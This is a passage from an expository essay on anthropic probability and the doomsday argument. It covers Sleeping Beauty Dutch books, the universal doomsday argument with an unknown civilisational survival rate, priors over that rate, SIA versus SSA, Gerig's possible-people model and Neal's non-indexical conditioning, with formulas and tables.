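Several philosophers have looked for a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock constructed one against Beauty if she says the probability of heads is one half. She bets $15 on tails on Sunday and $10 on heads at each waking, always at slightly better than even odds. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and wins about $10. If it lands tails, she wins about $15 and loses $10 twice. Either way she loses about $5.

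Bostrom replies that a fair price can differ from a probability when the number of bets depends on the result. Suppose you are 90% sure that the trillionth digit of pi isn't 7, and a stranger offers you an even bet on it, with a contract that requires you to make the same bet a hundred times if the digit is 7. You should refuse, although you are still 90% sure. Similarly, if Beauty bets on heads each time she wakes, she bets twice if she loses and only once if she wins.

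Whether she should allow for this depends on how she thinks about her other waking. Under evidential decision theory, she treats her choice now as a sign of what she will choose on the other day, so she counts the tails loss as $20 and refuses the bet. Under causal decision theory, she takes the other choice as given and counts only today's $10 loss. Rachael Briggs showed that a Beauty who gives heads a probability of one third and reasons evidentially is also open to a Dutch book. On Sunday she bets $15 on heads, and at each waking she accepts a bet that wins $5 on tails and loses $20 on heads. She again loses about $5 however the coin lands.

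So someone who says one half and counts both bets will accept the same repeated bets as someone who says one third and counts only one, and we can't tell them apart by their bets. Zhang argues that evidential reasoning suits Beauty better, because on Monday she hasn't yet made Tuesday's choice, and takes this to support one half. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) starts from causal reasoning and reaches a result that favours one third. If the payoffs simply add up, a Beauty who says one third always maximises her expected total, while one who says one half sometimes doesn't.

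Abramowitz drops the assumption that Beauty should maximise expected winnings. Instead, she stakes a fraction of her wealth and carries what she has left after one experiment into the next. Her wealth grows fastest in the long run if she bets nothing on Sunday and a third of her wealth on tails at every waking. She reaches this plan whether she counts experiments, with the probability of heads at one half and two bets if the coin lands tails, or counts wakings, with the probability of heads at one third. But she is still open to a Dutch book if she uses one half at each waking and judges each bet alone.

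All these defences of one half depend on tails producing more bets than heads. That is true before Beauty learns the day, and in God's Coin Toss before anyone sees a room number, when the coin has created either ten possible bettors or a thousand. So bets leave open whether the starting probability of heads is 0.5 or 0.0099. They count much more strongly against the 0.990 that SSA gives once someone learns they are in one of rooms 1 to 10, for the same reason that Beauty should refuse the $1,000 bet on ten heads. Ten people in those rooms can bet whichever way the coin landed, so a difference in the number of bets can't justify paying 99 cents for a bet that returns $1 on heads. Someone who would pay that has to value average winnings across everyone the coin created, or else, like Leslie, deny that the long run has any bearing on a single toss.

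## When the survival rate itself is unknown

Everyone in God's Coin Toss knows that the coin is fair, but we don't know the corresponding number for civilisations, the long-lived fraction f, which is the share of all civilisations that last. If we knew f and were sure that many other civilisations exist, we could take f as humanity's chance of lasting, whatever our birth rank. Since we don't, our early birth rank is evidence about f, because early people make up a larger share of everyone who ever lives if few civilisations last. According to the universal doomsday argument, we should therefore lower our estimate of f, and with it our estimate of humanity's chances.

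In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom shows that a known mixture of small and large alien civilisations cancels the doomsday shift. He adds that merely suspecting aliens exist doesn't cancel it if we have no idea what fraction of their civilisations are small, because our birth rank would then give us reason to think this fraction is larger than the ordinary evidence suggests.

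### An infinite universe and the risks that civilisations share

Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin named the argument in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* (2006) and based it on the theory that the early universe went through inflation, a phase of extremely fast expansion. In nearly all models, inflation never stops everywhere at once. It stops in some regions, such as ours, and each of these "island universes" is infinitely large as seen from inside. Quantum mechanics allows only a finite number of distinguishable histories in a finite region over a finite time, so among infinitely many such regions, every history that has some chance of happening happens infinitely often. Infinitely many planets therefore share Earth's exact history up to today, and their futures include everything that physics permits.

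If this is right, the process that produced us has certainly run many times. Narrowing the reference class doesn't bring back the single-world argument unless the class excludes everyone in other runs. Even the class of people whose experiences are indistinguishable from yours has infinitely many members, living in civilisations of every possible lifespan.

An infinite universe also makes f hard to define. Infinitely many civilisations last and infinitely many don't, and infinity divided by infinity has no definite value. The fraction you get can depend on the order in which you count. If you count the whole numbers as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, half of them are even. If you instead list two odd numbers before each even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on), you still reach every number eventually, but only a third are even.

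Knobe and colleagues use distance to fix the order. As a sphere of space grows, the share of civilisations inside it that last approaches a limit. This limit is the same wherever the sphere is centred, and it equals the probability quantum mechanics assigns to a civilisation lasting. So f is both a frequency and a physical chance, and to be uncertain about f is to be uncertain about that chance. Eternal inflation produces infinitely many island universes, but one is enough for the argument, because each already contains every possible history.

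For someone who accepts SSA, the size of the universe then determines which dangers an early birth rank makes more likely. In Knobe and colleagues' example, an asteroid that happens to be on a collision course with Earth threatens only us, so our birth rank gives us no reason to raise astronomers' estimate of the probability of such a collision. But the process that forms planetary systems may produce many asteroids nearly everywhere. That would shorten the average life of all civilisations, so our birth rank makes it more likely. By the same reasoning, we should worry no more than before about a particular nearby star exploding, but somewhat more that exploding stars are deadlier to nearby life than we think.

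The 2006 paper concludes that almost all civilisations will be short-lived, unless we previously thought that long-lived ones were far more common. Its formula puts a single best guess for the frequency of short-lived civilisations into Bayes' rule, as if it were the probability of a hypothesis. Gerig (2012), in *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds*, objected that the symbols change meaning partway through the calculation. He and two of the 2006 paper's authors then developed a version that assigns a probability to each possible frequency and reaches a much milder conclusion.

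### From a birth rank to an estimate of f

The calculation comes from Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*. They assume either that the universe is finite or that someone has solved the counting problems of an infinite one. Suppose that there are K civilisations, of which fK are long-lived with N_L people each and (1 − f)K are short-lived with N_S people each. As before, R is the population ratio, N_L/N_S. Every civilisation has N_S people with early birth ranks, meaning that they are among its first N_S members. SSA treats you as a random member of the whole population, so your chance of having an early rank is

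$$P(\text{early}\mid f)=\frac{K N_S}{K\left[(1-f)N_S+fN_L\right]}=\frac{1}{1+f(R-1)}$$

The chance of an early rank doesn't depend on the number of civilisations. If f is much larger than 1/R, the chance is close to 1/(fR), so R cancels when you compare two such values of f. Suppose that, depending on how planetary systems form, either 90% or 50% of civilisations survive their asteroids. An early rank favours the 50% rate by a factor of only 1.8, even if R is a million or a billion. But it favours a survival rate of one in a thousand over 50% by a factor of about 500. The advantage of a lower rate stops growing once f is below 1/R, because most people then live in short-lived civilisations and an early rank is unsurprising.

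Now let p(f) be your prior for f, that is, how you spread your belief over its possible values before considering your rank. For any given f, a fraction f of the people with early ranks belong to long-lived civilisations, so f is your chance of being in one. Averaging over f, with each value weighted by how well it fits your rank, gives the probability that our civilisation will last:

$$P(\text{long-lived}\mid \text{early})=\frac{\int_0^1 \dfrac{f\,p(f)}{1+f(R-1)}\,df}{\int_0^1 \dfrac{p(f)}{1+f(R-1)}\,df}$$

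The integral in the denominator, which we can call Z, is the probability you would have given to having an early rank before you knew it. Since f/(1 + f(R − 1)) equals [1 − 1/(1 + f(R − 1))]/(R − 1), the whole expression simplifies to

$$P(\text{long-lived}\mid \text{early})=\frac{1}{R-1}\left(\frac{1}{Z}-1\right)$$

The simplest prior treats every value of f between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Z is then ln R/(R − 1), where ln is the natural logarithm, and the probability of lasting is

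$$\frac{1}{\ln R}-\frac{1}{R-1}$$

With R equal to a million, this is about 7%. If you were equally unsure about humanity's survival but believed that we were the only civilisation, the ordinary doomsday argument would give you a probability of about one in a million. The ratio between the two probabilities grows with R. When R is a billion, the universal argument gives 4.8% and the single-world argument gives one in a billion.

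The result is so much milder because the updated probability is spread over many orders of magnitude of f. Each tenfold range between 1/R and 1 receives about the same share, which is one sixth when R is a million. So there is a one in six chance that more than 10% of civilisations last, which supplies most of the 7%, and a 5% chance that more than half last.

### Why the shape of the prior matters

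A person who gives humanity an even chance of lasting may be confident that half of all civilisations last, have no idea what fraction last, or think that either all of them last or none do. In all three cases her prior probability that humanity lasts is one half, but learning that she has an early birth rank affects it very differently in each.

McCutcheon, in *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, worked out four cases between the extremes, with totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion, so R is 1,000. The table adds the two extremes and, for each case, the prior probability that fewer than 1% of civilisations last. Every prior in the table averages one half.

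| Prior for f | Prior probability that fewer than 1% last | Probability of being short-lived, given an early rank |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Highest in the middle, 6f(1 − f) | 0.0003 | 0.664 |
| Uniform | 0.010 | 0.856 |
| Higher towards 0 and 1, rising logarithmically | 0.040 | 0.947 |
| Higher still towards 0 and 1, 1/(π√(f(1 − f))) | 0.064 | 0.969 |
| All or nothing, f = 0 or f = 1 | 0.500 | 0.999 |

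The right-hand column rises with the middle one. An early rank is strong evidence only for very low values of f, so it can make you pessimistic only if you already gave those values some probability. If you were sure that f lay between 0.4 and 0.6, with all values in that range equally likely, your probability of lasting would fall only from 0.5 to 0.493, however large R was. McCutcheon proves that, in general, the updated probability never leaves the range of values you thought possible for the true chance.

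The last row of the table is the single-world doomsday argument, because civilisations that all share one fate are like runs that share one toss. Gerig and colleagues make the same observation, but their equation for this prior swaps the two weights, assigning the probability of survival to the case where no civilisation lasts and the remainder to the case where they all do. With the weights corrected, their general formula gives the single-world result.

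McCutcheon thinks that Brandon Carter would have chosen a row whose prior is concentrated towards the extremes. Carter argued in 1983 that, since we don't know how long intelligent life typically takes to evolve, it probably takes either much less time than a star lasts or much more, because it would be a coincidence if the two times were about the same. By the same reasoning, it is likely that either nearly all civilisations get through their dangers or hardly any do. With such a prior, the probability of lasting comes out at a few per cent.

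The analogy with evolution is imperfect. Carter compared two durations with no known connection, so one could easily be thousands of times longer than the other. A survival rate depends on many dangers, some of which may destroy a middling share of civilisations, and on how civilisations respond, which may vary. Someone who thinks that survival depends mostly on local accidents and decisions has reason to prefer a prior with more weight in the middle, which gives a smaller shift.

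### Theories and chance events

McCutcheon offers his calculation as a reconstruction of Carter's unpublished argument. In the examples Carter published, he compared rival theories, such as the theory that life arises on most habitable planets and the theory that it hardly ever does. He didn't use the method to decide how a chance event had turned out when everyone agreed on its probability.

Suppose you think a coin is equally likely to have a 1/2 or a 1/3 chance of landing heads. You toss it once and see heads. The theory that the chance is 1/2 now has probability 3/5, and your confidence that the next toss will land heads rises from 5/12 to 13/30. The first toss doesn't affect the second. It changes your expectations about the second only by changing how much you believe each theory, so if you had known the chance from the start, your expectations wouldn't have changed.

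On McCutcheon's account, an early birth rank bears on humanity's future in the same way. It supports theories on which most civilisations are short-lived, which makes it more likely that ours is. If you already know the chance that a civilisation is short-lived, there are no rival theories for your birth rank to support, so your estimate doesn't change. Leslie gave the same answer for dice known to be fair, but not for dice that might be loaded.

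McCutcheon's rule combines parts of SSA and SIA. For chance events under an accepted theory, it weights each possible outcome by the number of people who would exist, as SIA does. A person in one of rooms 1 to 10 therefore gives heads a probability of one half, even if God tosses the coin only once. When comparing theories, the rule doesn't favor those with larger populations, so it doesn't support the Presumptuous Philosopher. The cosmologist Antony Lewis had proposed a similar rule in 2001.

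McCutcheon's rule depends on distinguishing a theory from a chance event, which can be hard in cosmology. Knobe and colleagues mention the possibility that chance events before inflation affected all regions together. Suppose one such event, with a known probability of one half, decided whether all civilisations in the universe would be long-lived or all would be short-lived. Suppose instead that there are two equally probable theories, one on which physics dooms every civilisation and one on which it dooms none. When R is 1,000, SSA gives a short life a probability of 0.999 in both cases, while McCutcheon's rule gives 0.5 for the chance event and 0.999 for the theories.

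He can explain the difference by saying that people who would have existed if the chance event had gone the other way are physically possible, whereas people who would have existed under a false theory were never possible. But the inhabitants start with the same even odds and have the same evidence in both cases. To estimate their chances of survival, they would first have to know whether some feature of the universe is a law or an accident of its early history, and nobody knows this for most features.

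### Several threats, and an unknown number of them

A single fraction f hides the fact that a civilisation may have to survive several dangers. Gerig and colleagues suppose that there are N independent threats and that a different unknown fraction of civilisations survives each one. The long-lived fraction is then the product of these fractions, f = f₁f₂…f_N. If each of them is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, the prior for the product is

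$$p(f)=\frac{(-\ln f)^{N-1}}{(N-1)!}$$

Before you consider your birth rank, the probability of surviving all N threats is 1/2^N. Afterwards it is approximately

$$\frac{N!}{(\ln R)^N}$$

provided that ln R is much larger than N. The table uses their exact formula.

| Number of threats, N | Probability of lasting, before birth rank | After, with R = 1 million | After, with R = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
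| 1 | 50% | 7.2% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 25% | 1.0% | 0.46% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.22% | 0.066% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 0.060% | 0.012% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.020% | 0.0029% |

More threats make the outlook worse because a civilisation has more to survive and because the product of several unknown fractions is much more likely to be tiny. The prior probability that fewer than one civilisation in a hundred lasts is 1% with one threat and 51% with five. Even so, the probability of lasting falls by a power of ln R, rather than by R as in the single-world argument. With five threats and R equal to a million, the single-world argument would leave a probability of about three in a hundred million.

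Gerig and colleagues describe the uniform prior for each threat as a reasonable reflection of our ignorance, but it is pessimistic, because it implies that the average threat destroys half of all civilisations. The row for N = 3 therefore doesn't suit someone who counts asteroids, supervolcanoes and pandemics as three threats but thinks that most civilisations survive all of them.

They also consider the case where we don't know how many threats there are, since nobody before the 1930s could have listed nuclear war. Here they assume that exactly half of all civilisations survive each threat, so that N threats leave a fraction of 1/2^N. They compare two priors for N. The probability of N threats falls off in proportion to e^(−(N/5)²) in one of them, which is half of a bell curve, and in proportion to (3/4)^N in the other. The two look similar at first. Both make the expected number of threats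 about three, and both give a civilisation about a 40% chance of lasting. (The paper gives these starting chances as 0.81 and 0.8, but its own formulas yield about 0.41 and exactly 0.4.)

For an early birth rank, such as R equal to a billion, the probability of lasting is about 0.02 under the bell-curve prior and about four in a million under the other prior.

The difference comes from how much probability each prior gives to large numbers of threats. Each additional threat halves f, which roughly doubles the probability of an early birth rank. Under the second prior, each additional threat is only a quarter less likely than the one before, so the weight on N grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step. It stops growing near N = 30, where f is about one in a billion and further reductions no longer make an early rank more likely. Someone who began by expecting three threats ends up believing there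 are about thirty. Under the bell curve, the prior probability falls more steeply with each added threat, eventually by more than half per threat, which outweighs the doubling. The most likely number after updating is about nine.

Gerig and colleagues show that you can tell in advance whether the argument will greatly lower your chance of survival by comparing your prior probability for very low values of f with the values themselves. If you think there is one chance in a million that only one civilisation in a billion lasts, and R is at least a billion, your chance of survival after updating is at most about one in a thousand. A scenario with a prior probability well below 1/R never matters, because an early birth rank can raise its odds by a factor of R at most.

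People's judgments are least reliable about these remote possibilities. When N is thirty, no evidence distinguishes a prior that falls like a bell curve from one that falls by a quarter at each step, yet the choice between them changes the answer by a factor of several thousand. Only someone with firm views about extremely hostile universes can therefore draw a definite warning from the universal argument.

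Olum doubts that such a universe would be credible even if the argument favoured it. If early people like us are to be typical when R is a billion, no more than about one civilisation in a billion can last. In *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* (2004), he says that civilisations might destroy themselves, suffer natural disasters or simply decide not to grow, but that it is hard to imagine this happening to all but one in a billion. Even if we accept the universal doomsday argument, it doesn't explain why nearly all civilisations fail. The model with an unknown number of threats could explain it, since thirty threats that each destroy half of the remaining civilisations leave about one in a billion. But we would have to believe in thirty such threats, most of which nobody has thought of.

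### Simpson's forecast

*Apocalypse Now?* (2016), by the cosmologist Fergus Simpson, turns the many-civilisations version into a forecast with dates. It starts with an unknown number of urns of unknown sizes. Someone numbers the balls in each urn from 1 upwards, pours all the urns into one and draws a single ball, which has the number r. The chance that the ball came from a given urn is proportional to the urn's size, but the chance of drawing a particular number from that urn is inversely proportional to its size, so the two effects cancel. The draw still rules out urns with fewer than r balls as the source, and it favours collections of urns with a small average size, in inverse proportion to that average.

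This formula extends the one from Gerig and colleagues from urns of two sizes to urns of any size. In an appendix, they show that in the general case, after you learn your early rank, the expected total size of your civilisation is the harmonic mean of the average sizes that the rival theories imply. If civilisations average 200 billion people on one theory and 200 trillion on another, with even odds between them, the harmonic mean is about 400 billion, while the ordinary average is about 100 trillion.

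Simpson assumes that civilisations vary in size according to a power law, as cities do. He gives equal prior probability to every order of magnitude for the smallest size. If r people have been born so far, the probability that humanity's total will exceed N is then r/N, for any N above r. So there is an even chance that future births will outnumber past ones. With about 100 billion births so far and 140 million a year to come, future births would match past ones in about 700 years. He puts the probability of extinction before 2100 at 13%, or roughly 0.2% a year.

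The median agrees with the one from Gott's prior-free method, as expected, because a prior that gives every order of magnitude the same weight contains no information about how large civilisations tend to be. The forecast also leaves out wars, diseases and anything else that might cause extinction, so the 0.2% figure is an estimate from birth rank without any evidence about specific risks.

Simpson challenges sceptics to say why a person's place among humans should be typical in space but not in time. Lampton (2020), in *Doomsday*, replies that we know how people are distributed across the globe but not across time. He lives in California at 37 degrees north, and population figures put him at about the 60th percentile by latitude. He can't work out his percentile among all humans ever born, because nobody knows how many births are still to come. He concludes that, given only what we know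 now, an early end to humanity and a distant one are equally likely, and that the doomsday argument predicts nothing.

Simpson partly answers this. He asks readers to imagine knowing only how many people were born south of them. For most people and most ways of drawing the boundaries, that number would still be a reasonable estimate of how many were born to the north. So not knowing the whole distribution doesn't by itself make a rank useless. Lampton's conclusion that both futures remain equally likely follows from SIA for someone who began with even odds, and it needs an argument like SIA's to support it.

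### Whether SIA removes the universal argument

SIA's cancellation also works when f is unknown. If there are K civilisations whatever f is, the number of people, and so SIA's weight for each f, is proportional to 1 + f(R − 1). This exactly offsets the probability of an early birth rank:

$$p(f\mid \text{early})\propto p(f)\times\left[1+f(R-1)\right]\times\frac{1}{1+f(R-1)}=p(f)$$

A uniform prior therefore gives humanity a 50% chance of lasting instead of 7%, and every row in McCutcheon's table returns to one half. Knobe and colleagues accept that SIA defeats all forms of the doomsday argument, but they set SIA aside as controversial. Gerig and colleagues write in their 2013 paper that they disagree with one another about SIA, and they work out what follows from rejecting it.

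Simpson denies that SIA has this effect. He says his forecast is the same under SIA and SSA because he treats the total number of observers as independent of how large civilisations are. Any total could come from a few large civilisations or many small ones, so giving more weight to larger totals, as SIA does, doesn't favour larger civilisations.

His conclusion follows from that assumption. Suppose the universe contains 200 quadrillion people, either in a thousand civilisations of 200 trillion each or in a million civilisations of 200 billion each. Each civilisation has 200 billion people with early ranks, so there are a thousand times as many people in our position if the civilisations are small. SIA then favours small civilisations by a factor of a thousand. But if there are a thousand civilisations whatever their size, the number of people in our position is the same and SIA favours neither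 size.

The disagreement is about whether the number of civilisations or the number of observers is independent of how long civilisations last. It seems more plausible that the number of civilisations is. How many arise depends on planets, chemistry and evolution, which all act before a civilisation meets the dangers that decide its lifespan. Simpson's assumption requires a universe of short-lived civilisations to contain proportionally more of them, and he offers no mechanism that would produce the extra ones. Grace's argument about the Great Filter has the same structure, but there the empty sky connects the number of civilisations to their survival, because it limits how many can have spread.

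Simpson also objects that SIA gives absurd results with a prior that gives every order of magnitude equal weight. If the prior stops at a total of 10^100 people, a follower of SIA who doesn't yet know her birth rank should be 99% sure that her civilisation's total lies between 10^98 and 10^100. This is correct, but learning her rank cancels SIA's weighting and leaves her with the original prior, with totals below her rank ruled out. The median total is then about 10^55 because of the prior itself, which gives the range from 10^98 to 10^99 as much weight as the range from 10^11 to 10^12. She therefore needs to choose a prior that she actually believes.

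## If every possible person exists somewhere

SIA cancels the doomsday shift because it gives a hypothesis weight in proportion to the number of people it implies, without limit. Gerig accepts the reasoning behind this but argues that there is a limit, because extra people make your existence more likely only until it is practically certain. He concludes that in a universe with enough civilisations to pass that point, the doomsday shift returns at nearly full strength.

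### God's rooms and the Devil

In Gerig's example, God makes a million numbered rooms and fills them in order, one person to a room. If the Devil exists, he arrives after room 10 is filled and destroys the rest; otherwise, God fills all million. You are in room 7, and before considering this you gave the Devil a 50% chance of existing. The Devil stands for whatever might end a civilisation early. The population ratio R is 100,000.

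Gerig supposes that God fills each room by drawing at random from a pool of N possible people, and that he may draw the same person more than once. He compares being born to winning a lottery, since your parents could have had a great many other children, and a million tickets give a better chance than ten. If God makes x draws, the chance that at least one of them is you is

$$P(\text{you exist})=1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^x$$

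When x is much smaller than N, this is close to x/N, so it grows in proportion to the population, as under SIA. With a single civilisation, the usual cancellation therefore holds and the probability of the Devil stays at one half.

The proportionality breaks down as x approaches N. The chance that you exist is 0.632 when x equals N and 0.993 when x is five times N. Beyond that point, a larger population gives a hypothesis almost no extra support, so almost nothing offsets the evidence from the room number.

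### Four hypotheses

Gerig then allows for so many civilisations that every possible person almost certainly exists. He sets N at 2 to the power of 10^15, a number with about 300 trillion digits, based on an estimate of the possible neural connections in a human brain. The exact value doesn't matter as long as it is enormous and finite. The Devil either stops every civilisation at ten people or stops none of them. Since there may be one civilisation or many, this gives four hypotheses, and Gerig assigns each a prior probability of 1/4.

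| Hypothesis | Chance that you exist | Chance of room 7, if you exist | Result with the pool of N | Result under SSA | Result under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil, one civilisation | 10/N | 1/10 | about 0 | 0.499995 | about 0 |
| Devil, many civilisations | about 1 | 1/10 | 0.99999 | 0.499995 | about 0.5 |
| No Devil, one civilisation | 1,000,000/N | 1/1,000,000 | about 0 | 0.000005 | about 0 |
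| No Devil, many civilisations | about 1 | 1/1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.000005 | about 0.5 |

To get Gerig's result, you multiply the two chances in each row and compare the products. The products in the single-civilisation rows are close to zero because you almost certainly wouldn't exist. In the other two rows your existence is certain, so the products differ only because of the room number.

SSA takes your existence for granted in every row, so the Devil is almost certain. SSA also leaves one civilisation and many equally likely, because the Devil treats all civilisations alike and the share of people in room 7 is the same however many there are. SIA in effect weights each row by the number of people in room 7. Each civilisation has exactly one such person, with or without the Devil, so it becomes nearly certain that there are many civilisations, while the probability of the Devil stays at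 one half. Gerig therefore agrees with SIA about the number of civilisations and with SSA about the Devil.

His formula contains both rules as extremes. If N were 1, everybody God created would be you, your existence would be certain in any populated world, and the results would match SSA. If N were infinite, your chance of existing would keep growing in proportion to the population, as under SIA. For N in between, the answer depends on how many people exist for each possible person. The next table assumes you know this number for a universe without the Devil. With the Devil, that number is 100,000 times smaller.

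| People created per possible person, if there is no Devil | Probability of the Devil, given room 7 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.501 |
| 1 | 0.613 |
| 10 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 0.990 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99999 |

Adding civilisations with independent fates makes the doomsday shift fade under SSA, whereas adding civilisations with a shared fate creates a shift under Gerig's rule, which gives none for a single civilisation. That shift requires far more civilisations than the observable universe could hold. By Neal's generous count, the observable universe could hold about 10^42 observers in its whole history, so Gerig's rule would still give a probability of one half even if every star had an inhabited planet. Gerig notes that the argument fails if the people who exist are always far fewer than the possible people, and he relies on cosmologists who think that the whole of reality is large enough.

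The limit helps Gerig answer the objection that SIA rewards absurdly populous theories. Once some theory makes your existence likely, a crank gains nothing by multiplying every planet by an unimaginable number, and Gerig says that a prior of one in a thousand is low enough to dismiss the crank. But the limit is so high that it hardly restrains theories below it. If the Devil exists, your existence multiplies the odds on many civilisations over one by about N/10, which also has about 300 trillion digits. This is far more extreme than the Presumptuous Philosopher's factor of a trillion, but Gerig welcomes it as a reason to believe that many civilisations exist.

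### Drawing one of your own copies

In a universe past the limit there are many copies of you, which Gerig calls instances. He assumes that the instance you currently experience is a random draw from all of them, and he says explicitly that this is an extra assumption, separate from the pool. Everything he concludes about the Devil depends on it. Suppose there are K civilisations. On average, K/N of your instances are in room 7, with or without the Devil. Without him there are 100,000 times as many instances in total, and nearly all the additional ones are in higher rooms. Under the random draw, it is therefore surprising to find yourself in room 7 if there is no Devil. The extra instances don't offset this by making you more likely to exist, because the chance that you exist was already 1.

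Someone who uses SIA will object that Gerig counts the extra instances against the no-Devil hypothesis but never in its favour. Gerig can answer that existing is a yes-or-no matter, and that a lottery player who is sure to win gains nothing by buying more tickets. They disagree about whether a second copy of you is a second chance of being you. If it is, the chances balance as they did with one civilisation, and the probability that the Devil exists returns to one half.

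The draw also requires an account of what makes two people instances of the same possible person. Gerig suggests that some complex arrangement of matter in the brain determines who somebody is, and he allows that you might have had red hair or lived on Jupiter. If this arrangement includes your memories, all your instances remember a 7 on the door, practically all of them are in room 7, and the draw gives you no evidence about the Devil. So the arrangement must exclude anything that differs between rooms. That is easy to imagine for people who haven't looked at their doors. It is harder for birth ranks, because a person born into a galactic civilisation would have a lifetime of different experiences, and experience shapes the neural connections from which Gerig estimates N.

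Gerig claims that his approach removes the problem of the reference class. Olum's version of the coin toss puts chimpanzees in the higher rooms, so a follower of SSA has to decide whether chimpanzees are in the class. Gerig, who uses monkeys instead, would only have to decide how likely a monkey is to be one of your instances, and he would probably say very unlikely. But even if a monkey in one of the 999,990 higher rooms is only a thousandth as likely as a human to be an instance of you, the probability of the Devil in a universe past the limit is still 0.990. It returns to one half only if the monkey's chance is close to zero, so the answer still depends on a judgement about monkeys.

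Neal's example about Jupiter shows another problem. He imagines that there will be at most 10^12 humans, and that if intelligent beings live on Jupiter, there will be 10^16 of them. SSA with all intelligent observers in the class divides the odds on their existence by about 10,000, because you would probably have been one of them. Neal finds this as presumptuous as anything SIA implies, and Gerig agrees. Gerig reasons that the extra people make your existence more likely by the same factor that they make your being human less likely, so your prior doesn't change.

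However, that cancellation happens only if the population is well below N. Suppose the universe is past the limit, and one theory says that planets like Jupiter are generally inhabited while the other says they are generally empty. You certainly exist under both. If you could have been born on Jupiter, then under the first theory a random draw from your instances gives a human only about once in 10,000 times. Gerig then has to divide the odds that Jupiter is inhabited by 10,000, as does the follower of SSA he criticises.

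### Whether anyone has your evidence

Neal conditions only on the existence of somebody with exactly your memories, so his method needs neither a pool of observers nor a random draw from it. He calls it full non-indexical conditioning because it leaves out indexical information, meaning information about which person you are or where you are in the world.

Neal uses an ordinary experiment to show why the memories have to be complete. An experimenter recruits between 1 and 20 people, with every number equally likely. Each recruit sits in a separate room and tosses a coin three times. You are recruited and get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on the fact that some recruit got this sequence, the probability that there are 20 recruits rises from 0.05 to 0.069. Neal thinks it should rise to 0.095, in proportion to your chance of being recruited. The figure of 0.069 is too low because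 there are only eight possible sequences, so with a dozen or more recruits somebody will probably get yours. But you also know your age, your hair colour, your school and what foods you like. Nobody else is likely to match all of that, so the chance that a matching recruit exists grows almost exactly in proportion to the number of recruits. Conditioning on everything you know therefore gives 0.095.

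The incomplete version reaches a limit for the same reason as Gerig's formula does. The complete version reaches one too, but only in a universe large enough to contain your duplicate. In Gerig's rooms, let ε be the tiny chance that a given occupant of room 7 has all your memories. With K civilisations, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^K$$

The Devil doesn't appear in this expression, because he never touches room 7. Neal's probability therefore stays at one half for every K, below the limit and beyond it. The limit alone doesn't bring back the doomsday shift, because Gerig also needs the random draw among instances, which Neal doesn't make. Neal similarly argues that the chance that somebody has your memories, including your birth rank, depends on how many species reach that rank and not on how long they last afterwards.

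Neal is suspicious of any view on which you are more than your memories. He argues that SSA without SIA amounts to supposing that everyone has a unique "essence" and knows what it is, and he would rather not introduce essences. Gerig's possible people resemble these essences, except that one possible person can have many instances.

Beyond the limit, though, Neal's method has a serious problem. Suppose the number on your door is 700,000. With one civilisation, that all but proves there is no Devil. But in a universe that contains every possible state of memory many times over, some occupants of the first ten rooms have your memories and wrongly believe their door says 700,000. Somebody with your evidence exists whether or not the Devil does, so the method would leave the probability of the Devil at one half, even though no door should have that number if he exists.

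Neal concedes that if the universe is infinite, conditioning on the existence of someone with your memories doesn't change the probability of any theory, and his method can no longer explain how we learn from observation. He advises ignoring infinity for now. His main reason is that the problem arises only in a universe vastly larger than the one we can observe. If each of the brain's 10^11 neurons stores a single bit, there are about 10 to the power of 30 billion possible sets of memories, far more than even a generous estimate of 10^42 observers in the observable universe. He doubts that inferences about our own neighbourhood should depend on whether reality is infinite or just extremely large.

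That may be sensible advice for astronomers, but it doesn't answer Gerig, whose argument assumes a universe of exactly the size Neal sets aside. Anyone who believes in such a universe needs a way to compare the copies that have seen the truth with the copies that haven't. Gerig's draw provides one, since nearly all your copies who remember the number 700,000 are really in that room. But SIA works as well in a finite universe, because far more people with that memory exist if there is no Devil, and it doesn't produce the doomsday shift.

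Neal's method does produce some pessimism, from a different source. Conditions that make your existence likely also make other intelligent species likely, and such a species might have settled Earth before humans evolved, or made itself known to us. Let p be the chance that someone with your memories arises if nobody interferes, f the tendency of other species to interfere, and V a measure of how many could have reached us in time. The chance that someone like you exists is then

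$$p\,e^{-fpV}$$

which is highest when fpV is 1. So Neal's method favours more intelligent life only up to the point where we would expect about one species to have interfered. It also favours a lower f. One factor in f is the chance that a technological civilisation avoids destroying itself. For a typical factor with a prior mean of 0.111, Neal's calculation gives a mean of 0.097 when V is 0.1 and 0.089 when V is 10. That is a fall of at most a fifth, and it depends on the absence of visitors, whatever our birth rank.

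### Whether a fair coin contains its own answer

Gerig thinks Leslie and Olum asked the wrong question about many worlds. They imagine God repeating the experiment with a fair coin and ask someone in a low-numbered room how the coin landed in their run. Gerig would instead ask how biased the coin is. He calls it "rather silly" to ask how likely a fair coin is to land heads and then treat the answer of one half as a discovery. If doom has a fixed chance of one half, nobody can consider whether it is nearly certain or very rare.

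Stipulating that the coin is fair changes the question, but it doesn't settle what someone inside the experiment should believe, which is what Leslie and Olum disagreed about. SSA and SIA imply different answers even for a single toss of a fair coin. Leslie didn't always make that stipulation either, since his loaded dice are an example of inference about a bias.

Gerig is right that humanity's position is more like that of someone who doesn't know the bias, but the setup of his example nearly fixes the answer. The Devil visits every civilisation or none, so only the two most extreme biases are possible. In a note, Gerig adds a third possibility, that doom strikes half of all civilisations, and still gets 0.99997 for universal doom with many civilisations, because he gives universal doom the same prior as the alternatives. If we remove universal doom and give even odds to "half are doomed"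 and "none are doomed", again with many civilisations, finding yourself in room 7 doubles the odds on "half" and raises your own chance of doom from 1/4 to 1/3. The near-certainty comes from giving substantial prior probability to the idea that every civilisation dies young.

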